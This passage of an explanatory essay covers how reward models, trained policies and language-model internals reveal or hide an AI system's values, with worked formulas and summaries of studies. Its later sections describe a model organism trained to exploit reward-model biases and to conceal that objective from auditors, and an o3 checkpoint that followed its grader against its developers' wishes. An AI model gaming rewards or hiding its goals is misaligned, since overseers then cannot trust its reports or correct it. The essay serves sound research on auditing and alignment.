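The scores are meant to represent the judgments of the people who made the comparisons, but these judgments have several sources. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers write guidelines, paid raters interpret them, and the resulting choices mix goals such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Lambert notes that in many popular datasets, a strong language model makes the comparisons instead of a person.

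The formula also pools the choices of raters who disagree. If 60% of raters prefer a blunt answer and 40% prefer a gentle one, the blunt answer scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. A mild preference shared by all raters could produce the same gap, even if every rater in the divided group felt strongly.

### The policy that ideal training would produce

Developers rarely train a language model to maximise the reward model's score alone, because it can then drift into strange text that happens to score well. They add a penalty for moving away from the base model, which here means the language model as it was before this stage of training. For a given question, training tries to maximise the average, over the answers y that the policy gives, of:

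r(y) − β ln(π(y)/base(y))

π(y) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, base(y) is the probability that the base model does, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert derives the policy that solves this problem exactly:

π*(y) = base(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of base(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

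r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/base(y)) + β ln Z

If we put this expression for r(y) into the quantity that training maximises, base(y) cancels and we are left with the average of:

β ln Z − β ln(π(y)/π*(y))

The policy has no effect on β ln Z. The average of ln(π(y)/π*(y)) measures how far the policy is from π*. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so the best policy is π* itself.

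Suppose β is 1 and a question has two possible answers. The base model gives answer A with probability 0.9 and answer B with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores B two points higher. If we set A's score to 0, A has a weight of 0.9 and B has a weight of 0.1 × e², or 0.739. Dividing each weight by their sum gives A a probability of 0.549 and B a probability of 0.451.

The reward model therefore predicts that people will prefer B 88% of the time, but the perfectly trained policy still gives A more often than B. B becomes the more likely answer only if its lead exceeds ln 9, or about 2.2 points. How far the policy follows the reward model depends on β:

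| β | Probability of B when it leads by 2 points | Lead at which B becomes more likely than A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 1.1 |
| 0.05 | Almost 1 | 0.11 |

The base model can still matter at the small values of β that developers often use, because real answers are long and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). If B has 100 tokens and each is half as likely as the corresponding token in A, B needs a reward lead of about 3.5 points to match A, even with β at 0.05.

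Some papers write β the other way up, with e^(βr) in place of e^(r/β). A large β then means a weak penalty.

### The implicit reward

The equation that gives r(y) in terms of the two policies defines the implicit reward, the reward function under which a given policy would be the ideal result of training from a given base model. In the example, ln(0.451/0.1) is 1.51 and ln(0.549/0.9) is −0.49. These differ by 2, which is B's lead. If training had been ideal, someone who had both language models and knew β could therefore calculate the reward model's score differences without access to the reward model.

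Direct preference optimisation, a 2023 method, uses this by putting the implicit reward into Bradley and Terry's formula and training the language model directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model. The paper that introduced it is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. Whether to train an AI system with a separate reward model is therefore partly an engineering choice.

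But an implicit reward describes a change from one model to another. If the base model had given A and B equal probability, the same trained policy would have an implicit reward 0.2 points higher for A than for B. The policy behaves the same way in both cases, so we can't infer from the implicit reward alone which answer the policy is more likely to give. We can also calculate an implicit reward for almost any two language models, even if nobody trained one from the other, so a model's having an implicit reward is no evidence that the model aims at it.

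### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues examined ten openly available reward models that did well on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary had about 128,000 tokens for reward models built from Meta's Llama 3 models and 256,000 for those built from Google's Gemma 2.

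One small Gemma reward model gave its highest score to "LOVE", followed by "felicity", other versions of "love", and "sonder", the realisation that every stranger has a life as vivid as one's own. A Llama reward model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest, with "opportunity" and "discovery" also near the top. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code.

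Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suggest that raters mostly saw these words in offensive answers, which they rejected, so the reward models learned to penalise the words themselves. The Gemma model's scores for "Jews" support this. The word appeared in some of the lowest-scoring short answers to both the "greatest thing" question and a "worst thing" question. If the model had scored the group as bad, the word should have scored well as an answer to the "worst thing" question. Training a language model on these scores could still make it avoid mentioning such groups.

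The researchers compared the scores with human opinion using EloEverything, a website where people choose which of two things they rank higher. The site had collected 1.8 million choices covering about 7,500 items (people, objects and ideas). For a random pair of items, a typical reward model agreed with the human ranking about 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Two reward models agreed with each other about 78% of the time. People put "Universe" first, while the reward models ranked it about 320th on average. "Black people" was about 200th in the human ranking and about 6,600th in the reward models' ranking.

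The website's users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the reward models were not given. The disagreement between reward models is harder to dismiss. Five of the ten ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another ranked *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and mathematics, first. Developers therefore can't treat reward models as interchangeable just because they all do well on the same test.

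Single words are also very different from the full answers that raters normally compare, so some of these scores may be accidents. The researchers used an automatic search to find longer answers with high scores, and many were ungrammatical. One ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" and scored 9.7, more than twice the highest single-word score on the "greatest thing" question. A trained language model would be unlikely to write this, because the base model gives it almost no probability. The answer that the reward model scores highest can therefore be completely different from the answer that the policy is most likely to give.

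### Values that come from the base model

The contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" might have come from the data or from the language models that the developers started with. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with lists of words that psychologists associate with "agency" (individual goals, such as freedom and success) and "communion" (relationships, such as love and family).

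Across 27 ways of asking for the best thing, Llama reward models ranked words about individual goals (agency words) higher than Gemma reward models did, and Gemma reward models ranked words about relationships (communion words) higher. The difference was moderate. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens for the Gemma models included five communion words and no agency words. The top ten for the Llama models also included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3.

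The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings. The gap was widest early in training and then narrowed, but with about 77,000 comparisons it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. With another dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of the difference but did not close the gap between Llama and a third model family, Qwen. Since the data and settings were the same, the starting model must have caused the difference.

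The language models showed the same pattern before any reward-model training. Christian and colleagues calculated the implicit reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model. The raw formula overweights words that neither model would ever say. A word whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion gets a log ratio of 6.9, while one that rises from 20% to 60% gets only 1.1. They therefore multiplied each log ratio by the word's average probability in the two models. "Freedom" then had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark.

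They checked this measure by training Gemma to answer such questions with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "tradition". The measure ranked all ten words highest, so it can detect a known change in what a model says. It shows that Gemma is more likely than Llama to answer "love", but not that Gemma cares about love.

The base model can therefore influence the trained policy twice, once through base(y) and again through the reward model's scores. Suppose the base model outputs "Freedom" 60% of the time and "Love" 40%, and raters have no preference between them. If a reward model built from the same base model inherits a half-point lead for "Freedom", the ideal policy with β at 1 outputs "Freedom" 71% of the time, an increase that doesn't come from the raters' preferences.

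### Different rewards with the same best policy

For agents that act over many steps, very different reward functions can make the same behaviour best. Engineers often add rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping, so that an agent doesn't have to reach its goal by luck before it learns anything. But these rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. In a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, an agent rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to its goal learned to circle the goal forever.

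Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping, the technique Dayan borrowed to explain "liking", is always safe. The engineer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a mouse must go from its nest through a corridor to a dish of cheese, and the trial ends when it reaches the dish. The cheese is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. The corridor has a potential of 5, and the nest and the dish have potentials of 0.

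| Move | Original reward | Reward with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Nest to corridor | 0 | 4.5 |
| Corridor to dish | 1 | −4 |
| Corridor back to nest | 0 | −5 |

Going straight to the cheese is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the original rewards and 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 with shaping. With shaping, going into the corridor and back is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0, so the mouse gains nothing by running back and forth. If the engineer had given 4.5 points for entering the corridor without subtracting points for leaving, running back and forth would have been the best policy.

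Both reward functions make the same policy best, although someone who saw only the shaped rewards might think the engineer wanted the mouse in the corridor and away from the cheese. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy either. Ng and colleagues proved that any other change could make a different policy best in some environments. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends their result by identifying every change to the reward that preserves the best policies in a particular task.

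Engineers can also move the shaping from the reward into the agent. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, considers agents that store a value for each action in each state. An agent that starts with the potentials already added to these values makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards, and under many rules for choosing actions the two behave identically. One mouse could therefore have the corridor's potential in its reward function and another could have it in its starting values, with no visible difference between them.

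Fewer such changes are possible when a language model gives a single answer to a question. With no steps in between, shaping can only add the same amount to every answer's score, and this cancels out when we divide by Z. But multiplying the scores does change the ideal policy, because doubling them has the same effect as halving β.

### Means mistaken for ends

A reward model can also treat a means as an end, as rewarding the mouse for being in the corridor does. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that wants to help her should cook more vegetables in the first case but look for healthier ice cream in the second, and it can't tell from her choice alone which case applies.

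Reward models usually can't make this distinction, because the standard method assumes that people judge what they see without considering what it will lead to. Marklund and colleagues analyse the case where people compare two possible next steps and count both the immediate reward and the future reward they expect. With enough such comparisons, the standard method learns the value function plus a constant. The reward model's scores are then forecasts of future reward, but developers use them as if they were the reward.

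Marklund and colleagues use a three-state example to show how much harm this can do. We can describe it as an agent that applies for grants. On any day without an open competition, one has a 1% chance of opening, and waiting is worth 0. Writing an application takes a day and is worth −1. Submitting it leads to a grant worth 20, and then the agent has to wait again. An agent that always submits averages about 0.19 a day.

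Suppose the reward model scores a day of writing at +1 because people know that writing leads to grants. Submitting every application now averages about 0.21 a day, but endlessly rewriting the same application earns 1 a day. So the best policy under the learned reward is never to submit, which is the worst possible policy by the original standard, averaging −1 a day. The reward model is wrong about only one of the three states, and it still scores a grant far above a day of writing.

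Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent needed a key to complete the level and had to use a ladder to reach it. The learned reward function gave points for being at the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed there indefinitely.

These failures depend on the task. In the grant example, what people ultimately want comes rarely, while the agent can repeat a useful step any number of times. Marklund and colleagues proved their result only for the three-state example, though they expect similar problems elsewhere. A chatbot that answers a single question has little chance to repeat a step for more reward, so the problem should be more serious for agents that work on long tasks. Ng and colleagues' theorem suggests fixing this by using the forecast as a potential, so that the agent loses the points when it leaves the useful state. But this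 works only if developers also have a reward function for what people ultimately want, which is what they were trying to learn.

### Test scores and the results of training

If a reward model's scores determined what the trained policy would do, better reward models should produce better policies. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,865 questions on subjects including mathematics, factual accuracy and safety. On most questions, a reward model had to score the one good answer above the other three.

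In the first experiment, a language model wrote 16 answers to each question in a set of tests separate from RewardBench 2, and each of 113 reward models picked one of the finished answers. Reward models that scored higher on RewardBench 2 also tended to pick better answers, with a correlation of 0.87.

Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train the language model Tülu 3, with β at 0.05. Before this training, Tülu averaged 54.1 on nine tests of ability. The weakest reward models tended to give worse results, but those that scored between about 50 and 68 on RewardBench 2 all raised its average to around 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse. They came from a different version of Llama than Tülu did, or had learned from comparisons on different kinds of question. The researchers found that scores on other tests of reward models were also only weakly related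 to Tülu's results.

One reason may be that such tests check only whether the good answer comes first, not by how much. In the earlier example, a reward model would pass the test whether it put B ahead by 0.01 points or by two, but the ideal policy would give B only 10% of the time in the first case and 45% in the second. Malik and colleagues cite work by Noam Razin and others, who found that training depends on the spread of a reward model's scores as well as on its accuracy. This doesn't explain why a mismatch between the two models did so much damage. Perhaps the policy wrote answers unlike those the reward model had learned to judge.

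Malik and colleagues studied only 17 reward models, and they measured skills such as mathematics and programming rather than values. Even so, their results show that developers can't predict the outcome of training from the reward model alone.

### What examining a reward model is good for

The reward model matters most when it helps to choose the final answer. Suppose a developer samples 16 answers from the base model in the earlier example and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one of them is B is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%, and the developer then keeps B even if its score is only slightly higher. Replacing the reward model would immediately change the system's answers, so its scores are part of how the system chooses, just as stored values are part of how an agent chooses when it acts on them.

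When a reward model is used only in training, its scores still show what training pushes towards. With the ideal policy in the two-answer example, B's share rose from 10% to 45%, though A remained more common. Developers can look for unintended scores, such as low scores for minority groups, and correct them before they use the reward model to train a language model. Such problems are easier to find and correct in the reward model than in the finished language model. When Christian, Kirk and colleagues looked at trained language models' most likely answers to the "greatest thing" question, they mostly found common words such as "The" and "A".

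Developers can also compare the reward model with the implicit reward of the language model it trained. If the two disagree, training fell short of the ideal or something else changed the language model. Current language models go through several stages of training, and a reward model may affect only one of them. Examples of good answers and automatic graders also shape the language model.

Even a perfect match would not establish the trained model's motive. One model might give honest answers because it aims at honesty, and another because it expects its grader to reward honesty, as the late o3 checkpoint seemed to. Both can have the same implicit reward on every question in training.

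## What a trained policy shows about values

After training, the policy selects the agent's actions, so it is the natural place to look for whatever the agent values. Researchers can record which actions it selects and, if it is a neural network, read and change the numbers it computes internally as it runs.

### One behaviour, many goals

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. There are a great many, always including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy equally good. To choose among the others, they suggested taking the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule is convenient, but the agent's actual goal need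 not satisfy it.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied agents that choose better options more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best. They proved that an observer can recover such an agent's reward function, up to a constant, by watching it act with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

Suppose a mouse can press a lever that brings some juice now and some more a step later, or do nothing, which is worth 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, it presses 87% of the time, which implies that pressing is worth about 1.9. The juice now could be worth 1.9 and the later juice nothing, or each could be worth 1. If a mouse with the same tastes but a γ of 0.5 presses 82% of the time, pressing is worth about 1.5 to it, which fits only if each juice is worth 1.

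The calculation works because we assumed a formula for how the mouse turns values into choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can learn without such an assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function plus a planner, which includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and the observer sees only the behaviour.

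For example, suppose an AI assistant praises every poem that users show it, however bad. Each row of this table explains the praise.

| What the assistant values | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Praising poems | Takes the action it values most |
| Criticising poems | Takes the action it values least |
| Nothing | Praises poems whatever it values |
| Honesty | Takes the action it values most, but mistakes bad poems for good ones |

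The last explanation depends on a false belief. Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, argue that nobody can estimate an agent's values from its behaviour without knowing how it forms its beliefs. Here we could at least check for the false belief by asking the assistant which of two poems a critic would prefer. If it answers well, the false belief becomes less likely.

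The other explanations are harder to rule out, because we can extend each of them to cover everything the assistant ever does. We can write a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the policy does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and add a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. We get the same behaviour if we reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner pick the lowest, or if we use a planner that ignores rewards and follows the policy.

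Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists usually do, doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than a description of the policy. An explanation in which the agent wants nothing is hardly any longer than that description, and turning a sensible explanation into its opposite takes only two minus signs. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish an assistant that wants to help and is good at it from one that wants to do harm and fails every time.

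They also argue, without a formal proof, that the explanation we would accept for a human's behavior is more complicated than these absurd ones, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values and biases would need many details like this. The argument depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. Someone could invent a language in which the right explanation is very short, but they would have to know that explanation first.

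People often agree about what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, such as that someone who loses at chess was probably trying to win. We have less reason to trust these assumptions for AI systems, although they may fit systems that learned from human writing better than they fit most others.

The result applies to an observer who sees only behaviour. Someone who could look inside the assistant might find a mechanism that predicts how users will react and selects the answer they will like best. Such a mechanism would be evidence against the explanation that the assistant wants nothing.

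### Asking language models what they prefer

Language models can answer questions about their preferences, so researchers don't have to wait for a situation that reveals them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the answers fit together as they would for an agent with stable values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They then gave 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which one the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They generally asked each question ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders.

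From the answers, they estimated a utility for each outcome, meaning a number for how much the model prefers it. Because models don't always give the same answer, each utility has an average μ and a variance σ², which measures how much it fluctuates. The probability that the model prefers x to y is then:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ converts its input into a probability using the bell curve. If x is ahead by 1 on average and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

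The larger models' answers were very consistent. A model that prefers a parrot to a painting and a painting to a bicycle should not prefer the bicycle to the parrot. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models'.

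The utilities partly matched what models said when they could answer freely. The researchers asked, for example, which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and that these become more coherent as models become more capable.

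Some of the values were disturbing. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They add that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

These exchange rates can be large even when a model only slightly prefers one country, if it gives little weight to the number of lives saved. The researchers assumed that the utility of saving N lives in a country is a ln N + b, where a measures how much the number of lives matters and b measures how much the country does. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their b's. A model with an a of 1 needs a d of 2.3 to have an exchange rate of ten, while a model with an a of 0.1 needs a d of only 0.23. If the variances are 0.5 as before, the first model would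 save one person from the favoured country over one from the other 99% of the time, and the second would do so only 59% of the time.

The answers could also depend on the wording of the questions. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the questions, renaming the options and placing the questions after long extracts of software code. The utilities from the different versions were highly correlated, so they weren't caused by punctuation or language. But a correlation across many outcomes is a fairly weak test. Two versions could give the same answer on whether saving a child is better than getting a parrot, and on hundreds of other easy comparisons, but give different answers on whether an American life is worth more than a Japanese one.

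The order of the options had a clearer effect. When models had no firm preference, GPT-4o often chose "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. A model that answers "A" in both orders has chosen each outcome once, so they counted it as a 50–50 preference. This made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices not used in the fitting. But averaging over the two orders would also help if the models habitually chose one position, so the improvement doesn't show that they were expressing indifference. Allowing them to answer "no preference" would be a more direct test.

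Telling a model to play someone else changed its answers much more than rephrasing did. The researchers had a language model answer as various American politicians. The utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but those it gave as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. One network can evidently produce several different sets of preferences, depending on a line in the prompt. Consistent answers are therefore not enough to show that the model holds the values they express, because they may describe a character it is playing. The character of the helpful assistant still matters more than the others, because it is the one most users deal with.

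Mazeika and colleagues also changed a small Llama model's utilities by training it on about 10,000 questions to choose as a simulated assembly of American citizens would. This reduced its political bias, including in situations outside the training data. Developers can therefore change these preferences without a reward model, but a model could learn to answer such questions differently without changing what it does in other tasks.

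A survey also can't show why a model gives its answers. The late o3 checkpoint, which followed its grader even against its developers' wishes, might give consistent answers because it consistently predicted which answers graders reward.

### Forecasts of success inside a language model

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers often study hidden states with a probe, a small separate model that they train to predict something from these numbers. Mazeika and colleagues found that simple probes could predict a model's utilities from its hidden states, and did so more accurately in larger models. This shows that the hidden states contain information about the utilities, but not that the model uses that information to choose.

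In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for something like a critic inside language models. They gave the models problems, mostly in mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value of an unfinished answer is then the probability that the model will get the problem right. They trained a probe to estimate this value from the hidden state, using temporal-difference errors, as the mouse's critic did.

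Xu and colleagues then removed the inputs that the probe relied on least. The probe worked about as well with only 1% of its inputs left. They call these remaining positions in the hidden state "value neurons".

The value neurons modestly predict whether a model will solve a problem, even before it has written any of its answer. Given one problem that a model went on to solve and one that it failed, the probe gave the solved one a higher value 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two sets of problems. The models' own stated confidence did little better than chance, at 52%. But question length alone was right 62% of the time, so part of the probe's accuracy may come from obvious signs of difficulty. Once the answer was complete, the probes mostly scored above 80% on another set of mathematics problems.

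To find "dopamine neurons", the researchers split answers into paragraphs and had the model continue several times from the end of each one. They estimated the value at that point as the share of continuations that ended correctly. If four out of ten succeed before a paragraph and nine out of ten succeed after it, the paragraph has raised the value from 0.4 to 0.9, a prediction error of 0.5. The researchers trained another probe to predict these errors and again found that a small share of the neurons was enough.

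One of these neurons became much more active when the model found the key step in a problem it had seemed likely to fail, and less active when the model made a mistake in one it had seemed likely to solve. The monkeys' dopamine neurons responded similarly when juice came unexpectedly or failed to come. But the match is loose overall. In one model, the correlation between predicted and measured errors averaged only 0.28 across all layers, even after the researchers excluded small errors.

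Earlier, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) reported signs of temporal-difference learning in Llama 3 70B as it worked out reinforcement-learning problems from examples in its prompt. The learning took place while the model read, without any change to its weights.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the value neurons affect what a model does by setting the top 1% of them in a single layer to zero. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights normally solved 75.2% of the problems in MATH500, a set of competition problems. With the value neurons set to zero, its accuracy fell to 20.3% when averaged across the four layers tested, and to 1.2% in one of those layers. Removing the same number of random neurons left accuracy at 74.6%, and removing neurons that an existing method had picked out as important to the network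 lowered it only to 65.8%.

The damage was mostly to reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the value neurons in the second layer intact and with them set to zero.

| Test | Intact | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 75.2 | 37.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.0 | 52.8 |
| ARC (science questions) | 82.2 | 66.2 |
| PopQA (recalling facts) | 42.6 | 46.2 |
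| EntityQuestions (recalling facts) | 27.2 | 24.2 |

Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. Training the probe on different answers might pick out different neurons, and some of the neurons may matter because their activity is unusually large, not because they encode a forecast.

### A forecast is not yet a goal

A chess commentator can estimate each player's chances without caring who wins. A network could likewise track its chances of solving a problem without making that estimate its goal. Xu and colleagues define value as the expected success of the current policy, and they note that their probes may need retraining if the policy changes much. By this definition, the value neurons encode a forecast, but the definition doesn't settle whether they also encode a goal.

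The simple actor-critic mouse kept walking to the dish after we erased its critic. The language model did much worse without its value neurons, so those neurons contribute to its performance. But this doesn't show that the model chooses by comparing forecasts. It may use the forecasts to detect its mistakes, or the same neurons may carry other information that it needs for mathematics. Removing a goal should change what an agent tries to do, but this model may have been trying to do the same thing and failing.

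A more informative experiment would change the forecast instead of destroying it. Researchers could raise the activity of a model's value neurons while it considers the worse of two ways to solve a problem. If the model then chooses that method, the forecast is guiding its choice, as stored action values do in some of the simpler agents.

Even this would not show whether the model is predicting reward or correctness, because the correct answer in these problems was always the rewarded one, just as the coin in CoinRun was always at the end of the level. Researchers could separate the two by teaching a model that its grader rewards a particular wrong answer. If the value neurons then became more active for the wrong answer, they would be predicting reward. If they stayed more active for the right one, they would be predicting correctness.

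The salt experiment is another reason for caution, because the rats' "wanting" changed while their learned prediction stayed the same. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, the value neurons would correspond to the learned value, not to κ, the factor for the body's current state. Xu and colleagues' experiments don't show whether language models have anything like κ.

The value neurons also seem to exist before a model receives any reward. Xu and colleagues compared a Qwen model trained only to predict text with two versions that other developers had trained further by reinforcement learning. When they compared the top 1% of neurons in the original with the top 1% in a further-trained version, about 28–29% of the neurons in either set were in both, compared with 0.5% for random sets. Predicting text could teach a model to recognise when an argument is going well, since what a writer says next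 often depends on it. The neurons are therefore less likely to hold a goal that came from reward, although reward training could teach a model to act on a forecast it already had.

Developers can make a system act on the forecast. Xu and colleagues had three models write four versions of each new paragraph, scored the versions with the dopamine probe, and kept the highest-scoring one. Average accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when they chose a version at random. The forecast helps determine the system's answers here, but only because the researchers built a procedure that uses it to choose among them.

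### A model that hides what it aims at

Researchers can more easily test whether an audit can uncover a model's goal if they already know the goal. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four human teams then investigated it, and some of the methods they developed later informed Anthropic's audits of its commercial models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues made a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it for others to study (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

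The researchers first trained the model to predict invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate or answers that recommend films. They then had the model write several answers to each of many prompts and scored each answer by how many of the biases it exploited. They used direct preference optimisation to make high-scoring answers more likely, but left five of the biases out of this stage.

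The model also came to exploit the five omitted biases more often. No training example had favoured those habits, so the model had apparently learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. It may instead have learned to act like the kind of AI system it had read about, but this too would be more general than a set of separate habits.

Examining the scores used in training would not have revealed this. They favoured chocolate and film recommendations, but none concerned the omitted biases or rewarded an interest in reward models as such. The connection between the habits came from the documents and existed only in the trained policy.

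In the last stage, Claude tried to get the model to confess its objective, and the researchers trained the model to prefer answers that concealed it. Before this training, automated questioning often got the model to confess. For example, when a user asked why it had expressed a probability in two formats, the model explained that reward models favour this. After the training, it said only that it found the format helpful. Its confession rate fell to nearly zero, even when the questioner already knew the objective or could write the beginning of the model's reply.

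Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to get the model to reveal information about reward-model biases when it was not speaking as the assistant. In one method, it wrote the user's next message. In another, it continued a passage that described an assistant's strange behaviour and stopped just before explaining the cause. In Marks and colleagues' original model, these methods revealed such information in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. At those rates, an auditor who took 20 samples would have a 21% chance of getting at least one revealing answer with the first method and a 91% chance with the second. In the new model, both methods failed almost completely.

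The researchers then examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into thousands of separate features. They ranked the features by how active they were as the model began its replies, and studied the top 20. One of these became active when the model gave a country's population in brackets, used unnecessary decimal places, recommended a film or told a user to vote, and also when it read the invented documents. This suggests that the model represented these different habits as having something in common, even after it had learned to deny any connection.

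The feature would have been hard to interpret for someone who didn't already know the model's objective. In the original Llama model, it was active mainly on scientific and technical text, including chemistry and machine learning. Sheshadri and colleagues did not hold another auditing game, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team find the objective. The feature's activity also doesn't show that the feature causes the model to exploit the biases.

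Training the model to hide its objective did not reduce how often it exploited the biases. A model's account of its motives can therefore change without its behavior improving.

### What each kind of test can miss

Behavioural tests study the system as people use it, and outsiders can run many of them without access to its weights. Their findings can be important even without an explanation, since a model that falsifies reports is dangerous whatever the cause. But the tests can reveal an unintended goal only when it leads to different behaviour from the intended one, as in CoinRun. A language model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

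Internal methods can detect what a model doesn't mention, as the sparse autoencoder did. But researchers usually need examples of what they are looking for. Xu and colleagues could train their probes because they knew which answers were correct. They have not tried the method on open-ended writing, where it is hard to say what the reward should be. To train a probe for "wants to please its grader", researchers would need models they already knew wanted this.

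Researchers can compare auditing tools on models with implanted goals, because they already know what the tools should find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalties or opposition to AI regulation, and built an AI agent that audits them with different sets of tools. However, a goal implanted through a short course of special training may look different inside a network from one that develops over long ordinary training, so a tool that finds the first kind might miss the second.

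Evidence from inside a model also needs interpretation. Suppose a feature becomes active just before the assistant praises a bad poem. The feature could represent the value of giving praise, a prediction that the user will be pleased, or a decision the assistant has already made. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty interpreting neurons that fire more when a monkey sees a better option.

Researchers can make progress by changing the beliefs and the internal activity of Sheshadri and colleagues' model separately. They could teach it that reward models now score film recommendations poorly, without rewarding it for leaving them out. If it stopped recommending films, it would be acting on its beliefs about reward models, much as Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed less for pellets they had come to dislike. If it kept recommending them, it would be more like the rats that had pressed the lever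 500 times. If it did stop, the researchers could repeat the experiment with the suspicious feature switched off. If the new belief then no longer affected the model's recommendations, but the model could still recall it and write normally, the feature would probably be part of what connects the model's beliefs about reward to its behaviour.
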